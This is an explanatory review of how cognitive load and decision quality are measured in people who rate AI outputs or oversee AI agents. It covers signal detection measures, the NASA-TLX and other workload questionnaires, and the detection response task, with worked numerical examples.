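# Measuring cognitive load in people who oversee AI systems and give them feedback

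## What do AI overseers and raters do, and what is cognitive load?

Cognitive load, or mental workload, is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Over the past fifty years, researchers have measured it in pilots, hospital staff and computer users, mostly to find out when a job demands more than people can give. The same question now arises for people who check the work of artificial intelligence (AI). Raters label, score or compare the outputs of AI systems so that developers can train or evaluate a model. Overseers review, approve or monitor what an AI system does and can intervene. Developers, employers and regulators rely on these people's judgment, and an overloaded, tired or bored person may judge badly without anyone noticing.

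### Four kinds of work

A rater might read a question about whether two medicines are safe to take together, then read two answers from a chatbot and pick the better one or score each. Developers use many such judgments to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The raters' habits can therefore pass into the chatbot.

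A different job is approving the actions of an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. For example, a programmer asks an agent to work on some software, and after a minute it requests permission to delete a folder. The programmer reads one line, clicks "allow" or "deny", and goes back to other work until the next request.

Other people see the AI's work only when it is finished. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on one patient. Still others watch a system that runs by itself and rarely fails. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, imagine someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

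| Work | Pace | Length of an item | How often something is wrong | Feedback on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing or scoring answers | A steady queue, often with a time limit | A few lines to several pages, doubled in a comparison | Often | Little, unless the queue contains items with a known answer |
| Approving an agent's actions | The agent sets it, and interrupts | A line or two, though the context may be long | Seldom | Quick if a bad action breaks something visible, otherwise none |
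| Reviewing finished work | The reviewer's own, up to a deadline | Long | Depends on the system | Late, when a fault comes to light in use |
| Watching a running system | Continuous | A stream without separate items | Very rarely | An accident, or nothing |

These arrangements are typical, but workplaces vary. The four differ enough that one remedy is unlikely to suit them all. Each of the programmer's decisions takes almost no effort, but problems arise from the number of decisions and from the habit of clicking "allow", which is called rubber-stamping if it replaces scrutiny. The person watching the vehicles may have too little to do.

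### What counts as effective oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. The minimum standard is that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. A higher standard is that the person detects inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. The highest is that the person and the system together do better than either alone.

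By this definition, an overseer's effectiveness depends on whether they catch faults, however comfortable or strained they are. Cognitive load matters if it changes what overseers notice or what they do about it, and the framework has room for both effects. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervention requires an overseer who is able to act and an action that is workable. Gaube and colleagues list the cognitive load of intervening among the factors that determine whether an action is workable. Sterz and colleagues list related conditions for the person in charge: power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, fitting intentions, and self-control, which includes the ability to stay focused on the job.

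Raters fit the definition only loosely, because someone who labels answers for training cannot halt anything. Their work is closest to what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people change a system by retraining or redesigning it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems during use and be able to step in, for instance by overriding an output or stopping the system. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. This account follows the legal summary in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar.

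### One rater, one afternoon

Writers on workload use "demand", "load" and "effort" loosely, which causes a lot of confusion. For example, a rater might start at one o'clock and compare 60 pairs of answers to medical questions, with four minutes for each pair.

The *task demand* is the 60 pairs, their length and difficulty, and the four-minute limit, which would be the same for any rater. The *cognitive load* depends on who is rating. A former nurse who knows the drugs by name uses less of her capacity on a pair than a colleague who has to work out every term. *Examining Mental Workload Relating to Digital Health Technologies in Health Care*, a systematic review, makes the same distinction between task load, which is external, and the workload that arises when a particular person does the task.

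*Mental effort* is the capacity the rater chooses to use. At two o'clock she reads both answers to the end and works through a dosage. At half past four she reads only the opening paragraphs and picks the tidier answer, although the task is just as demanding. Vogl, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for a Measurement of Incremental Workload*, a review for the US Army, likewise treat effort as something people voluntarily put in to keep up with a task. They also use the psychologists Norman and Bobrow's distinction between resource-limited tasks, where trying harder improves the result, and data-limited tasks, where it does not because the information is too poor. Rating is data-limited when, for example, an answer cites a clinical trial that never took place and the rater has no way to look it up.

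*Fatigue* builds up over the afternoon and carries over from one pair to the next. *Feeling the force*, a study of brain activity over simulated workdays, treats fatigue as a source of extra demand. Besides doing the task, a person has to keep herself in a fit state to do it, which takes more effort when she is tired. Pair 55 may therefore put more load on the rater than pair 5 did, even if the two are equally hard.

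*Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance* adopts a definition of *engagement* as the commitment to spend effort. The rater could be fresh and disengaged at one o'clock, or tired and still engaged at five. The paper also distinguishes the effort people invest from how effortful a task feels. The two often rise together in studies of workload but diverge in studies of fatigue. So the rater may well report at five o'clock that the work has never felt harder, just when she is putting the least effort into it. This is a problem for any questionnaire, including the most used one, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX).

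None of these definitions is generally accepted. *Human Mental Workload*, a survey of the concept, lists nearly 50, including one that equates workload with engagement. Kosch, Karolus and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Measuring Cognitive Workload in Human-Computer Interaction*, found no consensus in their field either, and they use "cognitive load" and "mental workload" as synonyms. The share-of-capacity definition is common, and *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026) uses it. That paper also states that errors become more frequent when load is very low as well as when it is very high. If so, a lighter job, such as that of the person watching the vehicles, is not always safer.

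### Capacity, resources and presentation

The idea that a task takes up a share of a person's capacity assumes that such a capacity exists. In the classic account, *Attention and Effort*, Kahneman (1973) proposed that there is a general limit on the mental work a person can do at one time, and that people have considerable freedom to divide this capacity among activities. Harder tasks draw more capacity, but supply falls further behind demand as demand grows, and less capacity is left for noticing other things. Researchers therefore measure load by adding a small secondary task, because slower responses on it show that the main task leaves less capacity free.

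Kahneman thought people have less control over their effort than the story of the rater suggests. He compared effort to the current drawn by a toaster. A person decides to make toast, but the toaster determines how much current it draws. Likewise, people choose what to do, and the activity then largely fixes how hard they work. In a 1968 experiment, he and two colleagues rewarded or penalised people by ten cents on some trials and two cents on others, and measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort. The larger sum made a marginal difference to pupil width in an easy task and none in a harder one, while the difficulty of the task made a large difference. Kahneman called the study far from conclusive. The two views may also be closer than they look, because a rater who starts to skim has arguably switched to an easier task, and Kahneman agreed that people can stop working whenever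 they like.

A single pool of capacity does not explain why people can drive and listen to the radio but cannot drive and read. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), divides the pool along four lines:

- perceiving and thinking, as against selecting and carrying out a response
- spatial material, as against verbal
- seeing, as against hearing
- within vision, the focal sight that reads text, as against the ambient sight that registers movement and orientation

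Two tasks interfere more when they share more of these resources. In a simple version of the model, each task gets 0, 1 or 2 points for difficulty and the pair gets 0 to 4 points for overlap, for a total of 0 to 8. If an overseer reads a difficult agent log while keeping up with an easy text chat, the tasks would get 3 points for difficulty and, because both consist of reading, 4 for overlap. The overlap would be lower if a colleague spoke the messages aloud. In a driving simulator, a slightly modified version of the model accounted for 98% of the variance in how much a second task impaired drivers' responses to hazards, but it predicted their lane-keeping poorly.

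That success concerns people who do two things at once and have too much to do. Wickens says that dividing mental capacity into several resources has little relevance to a single task, or to work well within a person's capacity. For a radiologist working on one report, it is more useful to compare the mental capacity the task demands with what she has available. A programmer whose agent interrupts him every few minutes is closer to the cases Wickens had in mind.

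Cognitive load theory comes from research on teaching and separates load by its source. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, start from the fact that working memory can hold only a few new elements at a time. *Intrinsic* load comes from the problem itself, and depends on how many elements a person has to consider together, given what they already know. Their example is the written word "characteristics", which is a single element to a fluent reader and a string of interacting squiggles to someone learning to read English. *Extraneous* load comes from how the material is presented. A third term, *germane* load, once meant an additional load imposed by learning. The three psychologists now hold that it adds nothing to the total and refers to the capacity people devote to intrinsic load.

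The distinction applies fairly well to review, although the theory deals with learners. Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether a change to a payment program could charge a customer twice. Following the payment logic imposes intrinsic load, which only a simpler change or a more knowledgeable reviewer will lower. If the requirements and the code are in separate windows, having to remember details while switching between them adds extraneous load, which a better screen layout would remove. Kosch and colleagues point out that researchers in human-computer interaction often mix this theory with Wickens's, although the two are about different things.

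### Telling bad items from good ones

Cognitive load matters because it affects the decisions people make. The percentage of correct decisions is a poor measure of how well people decide. If 5% of items are bad, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 95% of the time.

Signal detection theory gives a better account. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a detection task in this sense, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. Each item leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is. Bad items seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags an item when the impression passes a certain threshold, the criterion. Two rates then describe her performance: the hit rate *H*, which is the proportion of bad items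 she flags, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the proportion of good items she flags. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a z score, a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average bad item and the average good one, in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell bad items from good ones. The criterion, c, is zero when the reviewer has no bias toward or against flagging, and positive when she needs more evidence than an unbiased reviewer would before she flags an item.

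For example, a reviewer might flag 80% of bad items and 10% of good ones. The z scores of these rates are 0.842 and −1.282, so d′ = 0.842 + 1.282 ≈ 2.12 and c = −½(0.842 − 1.282) ≈ 0.22. She separates bad items from good ones well and leans slightly towards letting items pass.

Now suppose that by the end of the day she catches only 63% of the bad items. If her false alarms have fallen to 4%, d′ is 2.08 and c is 0.71, so she can tell bad items from good nearly as well as before but is more reluctant to flag them. If her false alarms have risen to 22%, d′ is 1.10 and c is still 0.22, so she has lost about half her ability to tell bad from good. A reminder of the consequences of a miss may be all she needs in the first case but would do little in the second. Stanislaw and Todorov report that when factory inspectors find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance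 decrement, the usual cause is a change of criterion. Similarly, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that two designs for AI-assisted decisions can produce equal accuracy while shifting people's criterion differently, and that expertise in the subject does not protect against the shift.

A high criterion is not always a fault, either. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same formulas to people who check AI-assisted work, also gives the best threshold in terms of how common errors are and what each outcome is worth:

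$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{good})}{\Pr(\text{bad})} \cdot \frac{V_{\text{CR}} + C_{\text{FA}}}{V_{\text{H}} + C_{\text{M}}}$$

V is the value of a correct pass (CR) or a hit (H), and C is the penalty for a false alarm (FA) or a miss (M). The reviewer should flag an item only if her impression of it is at least β* times as likely to come from a bad item as from a good one. The logarithm of β* equals c multiplied by d′. With 5% bad items and equal stakes, β* is 19, and the best criterion for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.12 is about 1.39. She would then catch only 37% of the bad items, even if she were neither overloaded nor lazy. Her actual criterion of 0.22 makes sense if the stakes on a bad item are about twelve times those on a good one. So missing rare faults does not by itself show that load was the reason.

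The kinds of work also differ in which measures they yield. Approving or refusing is a yes/no task and yields both measures. Scoring on a scale yields several criteria, one for each step between neighbouring marks. Comparing two answers involves no criterion, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, provided that the rater has no prior leaning towards either position. The reviewer with a d′ of 2.12 would pick out the bad item in a pair about 93% of the time, however strict or lenient she is, so a rater could grow more lenient over a month without its showing in her comparisons.

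The formulas assume that impressions of good and bad items both follow bell curves of equal width, which researchers can test with ratings on a scale but not with a yes/no task. The formulas can also fail when faults are rare. An overseer who has met three real faults in a month can only have a hit rate of 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, and at 0 or 1 the z score is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of bad items, and does the same for false alarms and good items. Three catches out of three then become 3.5 out of 4, or 88%. This makes the z score finite, but three faults are still very little evidence about anyone. To measure the sensitivity of a person who watches for rare faults, an employer has to wait a long time or plant known faults, called seeded errors, among the ordinary items.

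## What do workload questionnaires measure?

Sensitivity and criterion describe a reviewer's decisions, but not how hard she works to make them. Researchers have devised many questionnaires that ask people this, and they use the NASA-TLX far more than any other. Respondents mark six scales after a period of work, and the researcher combines the marks into one score from 0 to 100.

### How Hart and Staveland built the NASA-TLX

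Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the cost a person incurs to reach a certain level of performance. This is broader than the share of capacity that a task takes up, because it includes frustration and physical strain. They also noticed that people mean different things by the word. One person rates his workload by how difficult the task was and another by how hard he tried. Nobody can tell which from a single number, so Hart and Staveland looked for a set of narrower questions.

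Hart and Staveland first asked people in many occupations which of 19 factors amounted to workload. The answers ruled out few factors, because more than 60% of respondents agreed on each of at least 14. They then drew on 16 experiments in which 247 people did tasks ranging from simple mental tests to simulated flights and rated each task on ten scales, including overall workload. From the resulting 3,461 sets of ratings, they looked for scales that responded to changes in a task, rose and fell with overall workload, and did not duplicate one another. They wanted no more than six scales, so that people could answer during real work.

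The NASA-TLX has no separate scale for stress because stress overlapped with nearly everything else. It also has no question about fatigue, because fatigue had little connection with workload ratings and people seemed to regard it as separate. However, most of the experiments did not vary fatigue, so they were a weak test of whether it belongs. An employer who wants to know how tired raters get over an afternoon has to ask them separately.

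Hart and Staveland also split the original difficulty scale into mental and physical demand, and merged mental and physical effort into one scale, a choice they admit was arbitrary. They then had six men do 13 tasks. The six new scales together accounted for 78% to 90% of the variance in ratings of overall workload, depending on the type of task. In another study, people rated the same tasks again four weeks later, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83.

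### One rater's score

The full version has two parts. The rater marks a point on a line for each scale, and the researcher converts the mark to a number up to 100. The rater also compares the scales in all 15 possible pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the task's workload. The number of times the rater picks a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5.

Suppose the rater who compares 60 pairs of medical answers fills in the questionnaire at five o'clock:

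| Scale | Question | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, remembering and searching did the task require? | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity did it require? | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure did you feel? | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Performance | How successful were you? (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 30 | 1 | 30 |
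| Effort | How hard did you have to work to perform as you did? | 75 | 4 | 300 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged did you feel? | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Total | | 300 | 15 | 1,020 |

With *r* for a rating and *w* for its weight, the two usual scores are:

$$\text{weighted} = \frac{\sum w_i r_i}{15} = \frac{1020}{15} = 68, \qquad \text{raw} = \frac{\sum r_i}{6} = \frac{300}{6} = 50$$

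The raw version leaves out the 15 comparisons and averages the ratings. In this example, its score is 18 points lower. Half of the gap comes from including physical demand, since the other five ratings average 59. The rest arises because the rater gives the most weight to the scales she rated highest.

In desk work, physical demand is nearly always close to zero, which lowers every raw score. If it stays at 5, the raw score cannot exceed 84 even if every other rating is 100. It also makes changes in the raw score smaller. If a better screen layout cut her mental demand from 80 to 56, her weighted score would fall by 8 points and her raw score by 4. An employer who compares his raters' raw scores with weighted scores from a published study may wrongly conclude that their job is easy.

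*Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026) analysed ratings from 711 simulator missions flown by 20 pilots, who also work sitting down. Physical demand averaged 14, while the other scales averaged 41 to 55. Leaving out physical demand kept the missions in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the five-scale and six-scale averages. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the two averages share five ratings. The average score rose from about 43 to about 49. Leaving out the physical scale therefore matters little to an employer who wants to know which batches are hardest, as long as everyone uses the same version, but it matters considerably to anyone comparing levels between studies.

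### Are the weights worth having?

Hart and Staveland introduced weights because people's ratings of the same task differed so much. In the 16 experiments, a weighted score varied about 20% less between people than a single rating of overall workload did. But those weights came from a test before the tasks, in which people said what workload meant to them in general. They did not make the score much more sensitive to a task's difficulty, so Hart and Staveland proposed that people choose between the scales after each type of task, with that task in mind. Hart's 2006 paper, *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, instead describes weights that people give at the start of a study, according to their personal definition of workload.

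The 15 comparisons also restrict the weights a person can give, as Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021) point out in *Weight watchers*. A person who answers consistently always ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, as the medical rater did. Her most important scale can never count for more than a third of the score, and her least important one does not count at all. If she thinks effort and time pressure matter equally, she can express that only by contradicting herself, for example by choosing effort over frustration, frustration over time pressure and time pressure over effort.

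Virtanen and colleagues asked 20 fighter pilots for their weights. Fifteen of them produced exactly this sequence, and 18 gave physical demand a weight of zero. Sixteen of the pilots then rated 715 simulated missions. In 629 of these, the pilot gave a rating above zero to a scale that his own weights removed from the score. The average was 50.3 with the original weights and 43.0 without weights. It was 47.0 with a method called Swing, in which a person gives 100 points to the most important scale and up to 99 to each of the others. No pilot gave any scale zero points under Swing. (Mansikka and Virtanen report the same number of pilots with the same average flying hours, so the two papers probably share most of their data.)

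The choice of weights therefore changes the score, but nobody had an independent measure of the pilots' real load, so we can't tell which score is closest to it. Hart surveyed 550 studies and found 29 that compared the raw and weighted versions. She concluded that "it seems you can take your pick," because the raw version was more sensitive in some studies, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest.

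Babaei, Dingler and colleagues go further in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (2025) and call the weighting obsolete. Virtanen and colleagues accept the raw version only where the six scales matter about equally, which is not true of desk work. Leaving out physical demand would remove the most obvious inequality. But Hart says that anyone who adds or removes scales should test the new version before relying on it, and warns that keeping the old name makes other people's results hard to compare.

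### Other questionnaires

The Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT) covers time load, mental effort and psychological stress. After a task, the participant rates each as low, medium or high, which gives 27 possible combinations. Before the study, she sorts 27 cards, one for each combination, from least to most workload. A statistical method called conjoint analysis then converts her ordering into a number for each combination. SWAT is attractive because equal steps in these numbers should represent equal steps in workload, at least as she defines it.

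Hart and Staveland acknowledge this advantage but argue that three levels are too few, because most tasks fall in the middle and people avoid the extremes. They also object that conjoint analysis requires the three factors to be independent, whereas time pressure, mental effort and stress had correlations of at least 0.45 with one another in their experiments. They were designing a competitor to SWAT, but they also criticized their own earlier nine-scale score. When experimenters varied the difficulty of a tracking task, the changes accounted for only 9% of the variance in that score and 6% in SWAT, and Hart and Staveland thought neither was good enough.

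The Paas scale has a single question, about how much mental effort the person invested, with nine possible answers. It comes from research on cognitive load in learning, where Babaei and colleagues recommend it over the NASA-TLX. It is quick enough to use after every item. But a rater who has started to skim could truthfully report less effort, and her employer might mistake the lower score for an improvement.

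The Multiple Resources Questionnaire (MRQ) builds on Wickens's model. It has 17 items, each rated from 0 (no usage) to 4 (extreme usage). They cover short-term memory, speech, faces, touch, various kinds of spatial judgment, and the recognition of words, letters or digits by sight. A designer can learn more from these ratings than from a high frustration score. For instance, if an overseer reports heavy use of both reading and listening, moving alerts from sound to text would probably be a mistake.

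However, the MRQ has no items about reasoning, which is a serious gap for people who judge text. A rater who spends four minutes working out whether an argument is valid can report that she read and used short-term memory, but most of her other answers would be 0, so her average would stay low no matter how hard she thought.

All these ratings normally come after the work, so they depend on memory. Hart and Staveland point out that each moment's experience replaces the last, and that a later rating can only use what the person retained. Babaei and colleagues describe a distinction between peak load, average load, and accumulated load, which grows with the length of the task. A rating at the end may reflect any of the three. An overseer who had fifty-five quiet minutes and five frantic ones might rate the load for the hour as moderate or very high.

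The Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) avoids much of this problem. The person answers one question several times during the task, so the researcher can see when load rose and fell. But each question interrupts the person. If someone watching a fleet of vehicles is close to dozing off, the question might rouse them and so change the load it is supposed to measure.

| Questionnaire | Preparation | Answers each time | Suits |
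|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, raw | None | 6 | The end of a batch or a long review |
| NASA-TLX, weighted | 15 comparisons for each type of task | 6 | Jobs whose load comes from different sources |
| SWAT | Sorting 27 cards | 3 | Several ratings in one session |
| Paas scale | None | 1 | Single items in a queue |
| MRQ | None | 17 | A one-off study of what a job or screen requires |
| ISA | None | 1, repeated during the task | Changes over a long watch |

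The six NASA-TLX ratings took people less than a minute in Hart and Staveland's studies, and the comparisons took no more than two. That is little time after an hour's review, but completing the ratings after each of 60 pairs could add most of an hour. A programmer who approves an agent's action in five seconds would spend longer on the questionnaire than on the work. Time may not be the main burden, though. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) ran an online survey on the load of filling in the questionnaire itself. The full version imposed slightly more load than a shortened one, mainly because the procedure frustrated people rather than because it took longer.

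### Load, or how difficult the task seemed?

Some critics argue that people who fill in the NASA-TLX report how difficult a task seemed, not the load they were under. For example, the former nurse may see that a question about dosage is difficult and still answer it with capacity to spare. Her colleague may think a question is easy because he has missed a complication.

Hart and Staveland's data give the objection some support. Of their nine original component scales, task difficulty was most closely related to overall workload, accounting for 69% of its variance. Mental effort came next with 53%. The definition of mental demand in the final questionnaire still includes the question of whether the task was "easy or demanding, simple or complex".

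One argument for workload questionnaires is that workload has no physical unit and no true value to check a rating against, and that the experience matters in its own right. People who feel they have too much to do may hurry, drop parts of the task or settle for a lower standard, even when the demands are low. If so, an employer who worries about hasty approvals has good reason to ask how difficult the work feels.

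Matthews (2019) sets out a similar position, in which subjective measures describe how people perceive themselves and are only loosely related to what happens in the brain or in the processing of the task. That is a reasonable defence, but it implies that a low score is not evidence that an overseer has spare attention to notice a fault.

The performance scale causes a particular problem in AI oversight because raters and overseers often get no feedback on their own work. The medical rater marked her performance at 30, which is fairly good. If she then learned that she had missed half of the dangerous answers and changed her mark to 80, her raw score would rise from 50 to 58, although she did the same work. People who approve everything may believe that they are doing well, which lowers their score.

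### Can the ratings be added up?

Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, object to how the index is calculated. Their argument concerns the level of measurement, which determines which arithmetic is valid for a set of numbers. If ratings only rank experiences, the difference in workload between 40 and 60 may not equal the difference between 60 and 80. An average then depends on the arbitrary choice of numbers assigned to the ranks.

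For example, suppose a rater marks task A at 80 for mental demand and 20 for frustration, and task B at 45 for both. Task A has the higher average workload, 50 to 45. If the scale were numbered differently, so that the 80 became 60 but the 20 and 45 stayed the same, the marks would keep their order, but task A's average would drop to 40 and task B would have the higher workload.

Hart and Staveland conceded much of this in 1988. They wrote that their scores did not form a ratio scale, so a score of 80 does not mean twice the workload of a score of 40, and that even equal intervals between scores were doubtful. They relied instead on how the scores rose and fell with the experimental changes in the tasks. Psychologists also disagree about the rules for levels of measurement, and Williams notes in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* that many researchers are unsure what those rules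 are based on and whether to follow them rigidly.

If a rater marks one task higher than another on all six scales, the objection doesn't affect which task scores higher, because the order is the same under any positive weights and any numbering that keeps the ratings in order. It can affect the result when the scales change in different directions, such as when a new review screen lowers effort but raises frustration. It is then safer to report the scales separately. Babaei and colleagues advise researchers to compare scores with tests that use only their rank order. This removes one dubious assumption, but not the one made in averaging six ratings into a score.

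The original manual reported no test of whether the six scales measure one thing, according to the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), a checklist of how researchers developed the questionnaire. Users have often complained that the scales overlap. Hart replies that they overlap because they all measure some aspect of the same underlying thing.

Later analyses only partly support her. In a study by Babaei and colleagues, all six scales loaded on one factor. Among Mansikka and Virtanen's pilots, they fell into two groups, with mental demand, time pressure and frustration in one, and performance and effort in the other. In *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022) cite earlier analyses that also cast doubt on a single factor. They replaced frustration with emotional demand, and performance with the demand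 of monitoring one's performance. The second change is promising for oversight, since people can presumably report how closely they had to watch their own work even if they do not know how well they did. How the scales group may well depend on the job, in which case a total score could combine different things for a pilot and a rater.

### A test with 98 people

Babaei and colleagues examined how researchers in human-computer interaction use the NASA-TLX questionnaire. They searched the proceedings of CHI, the field's main conference, from 1981 to 2020. Of the 270 full papers since 2011 that measured mental workload, all but two used the NASA-TLX.

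They then read a random sample of 75 papers. These used 22 different terms for what the questionnaire measured, from "workload" to "task difficulty". Fourteen papers reported using the raw version and two the weighted one, but most did not make clear which they used. Twenty never calculated an overall score. Only five mentioned whether people answered on paper or on a screen, although Hart and Staveland found that scores were 7 points higher on a computer than on paper. The sample is too small for precise percentages, as Babaei and colleagues acknowledge, but it shows that two published scores are often not comparable.

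They also ran an experiment to test whether the raw NASA-TLX and the MRQ agree, and whether either responds to the difficulty of the task. They recruited 100 people online and analysed the data of 98. Participants typed sentences using only the space bar, which they pressed when the right group of letters was lit on the screen. The groups lit up in turn, each for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. Each participant used only one version.

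The results were poor for both questionnaires:

- The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23.
- The average NASA-TLX score was 52 for the easy version and 48 for the hard one, which is the wrong way round, though the difference was not statistically significant.
- The average MRQ score was 1.42 for the easy version and 1.56 for the hard one, also not a significant difference.
- Neither score was much use for predicting how fast people typed. The rank correlations were −0.23 for the NASA-TLX and −0.16 for the MRQ.

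If workload is a real state that questionnaires detect, two good questionnaires should rank people in much the same order. The low agreement may therefore mean that "workload" is only shorthand for whatever a particular questionnaire measures. Babaei and colleagues lean towards this reading, though they allow that the two questionnaires may capture different parts of something real. Questionnaire scores also often disagree with other kinds of workload measure.

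The lack of an effect of difficulty on the ratings is weaker evidence than it looks. Each participant saw only one version and so had nothing to compare it with, as Babaei and colleagues acknowledge. The hard version also may not have been much harder. They cite the fact that the highlight moved 11.8 times for each character typed in the hard version and 5.6 times in the easy one, but it also moved twice as fast in the hard version. By their formula for typing speed, these averages give about two words a minute in both. Participants in the hard group missed more chances to press the key, but each miss delayed them half as long. Perhaps the two versions were about equally taxing and the ratings reflected that.

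Hart wrote in 2006 that when scores do not differ, it is almost impossible to tell whether the questionnaire failed to detect a difference or the workload really was the same. She also did not expect scores to follow performance closely, because a person may do well at a hard task while under great strain. Designers need to know about both the performance and the strain.

### Comparing tasks and people

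A workload rating depends on what the person compares the task with. Hart and Staveland doubted that people have a fixed inner scale of workload. They thought it more likely that people compare a task with similar ones, and that switching between easy and hard tasks changes where they set the ends of the scale. A rater who spent Monday on long legal documents may find Tuesday's medical questions light, while a colleague who spent Monday on one-line jokes may find the same questions heavy.

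Hart accepts that this happens and considers it a general problem with subjective ratings. The remedy is to show everyone the same examples of light and heavy work beforehand and to control the order of tasks. The examples have to resemble the job because different tasks are demanding for different reasons, so a tiring hour of data entry, for instance, would not help anyone judge an hour of reviewing code.

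Babaei and colleagues tested whether an earlier task affects the workload rating of a later one. Before typing, each participant did a memory task, once in an easy form and once in a hard one. The average NASA-TLX score for the typing was 49.9 after the easy form and 50.6 after the hard one, which is no sign of an effect. They add that the questionnaire did not detect the difficulty of the typing, so it might have missed this effect too. Participants also had explicit instructions to rate only the typing, whereas raters at the end of a mixed working day usually have no such instructions.

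People also differ in how they rate the same task. In Hart and Staveland's data, the standard deviation of overall workload ratings for a task was often as much as half the average, though people ranked the tasks in a much more consistent order. A rater's score is therefore more informative when compared with her own scores for other work than with a colleague's. If one overseer reports 70 and another 45, they may be under different loads or may use the scale differently.

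For the same reason, there is no accepted score above which a person is overloaded. Hart called this the elusive "redline" and thought researchers were a long way from finding one that would hold across tasks. Published averages are only a rough guide. Babaei and colleagues cite Hertzum's review of 556 papers, in which the average score was 42, and Grier's review of 237, in which scores ranged from 6 to 88.5. Grier also found two groups who had nothing to do but wait, and they reported workloads of 12 and 15. The medical rater's raw score of 50 is a little above Hertzum's average and her weighted score of 68 is far above it, but her employer cannot tell from either score whether she is still reading the answers properly.

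## What can secondary tasks and body signals show?

Secondary tasks and body signals can track cognitive load from minute to minute, which a questionnaire at the end of the day cannot. They also do not depend on what people notice and remember about their own work. With a secondary task, researchers infer load from how much more slowly people respond to a second task during their main work. Body signals are changes in the eyes, brain, heart and skin that tend to accompany mental work. Slow responses and wide pupils have other causes too, so an employer still has to work out the cause.

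### The detection response task

Secondary tasks have the longest history of any workload measure, according to *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*. Most researchers design their own tasks. *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations* (Esmaeili Bijarsari, 2021) found that few test whether their task is valid or explain why they chose it, which makes results hard to compare.

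The detection response task (DRT) is the main exception. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standardised it for research on drivers as ISO 17488, *Road vehicles* (2016), which sets out the timing and scoring. A light or a small vibrating motor switches on at random intervals of three to five seconds, and the person presses a button as soon as they notice it. The signal stops when they respond, or after one second.

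A press counts as a hit if it comes between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds (ms) after the signal starts. An earlier press is premature. Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, cite an experiment in which people took about 109 ms to respond even to a very loud tone. A press after 2,500 ms, or no press, is a miss. Researchers calculate the average response time for hits and the hit rate, which is hits divided by signals, excluding any signal with a premature press. When participants work at a desk, researchers compare both results with a baseline in which the person does only the DRT.

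Suppose the medical rater does the DRT alone for two minutes, and then for two minutes while she compares answers about drug doses. Signals come every four seconds on average, so she gets about 30 each time. In the baseline she responds to all of them, in 300 ms on average. While she compares answers, she presses too early once, misses one signal and responds to the other 28 in 480 ms on average:

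$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{28}{30 - 1} = 97\%, \qquad \text{slowing} = 480 - 300 = 180 \text{ ms}$$

Her slower responses are evidence of load, but her average response time leaves out the signal she missed, when she may have been thinking hardest. If she had pressed after 2,600 ms and the press had counted, her average would have been 553 ms. A researcher who reports only response times can therefore understate the load.

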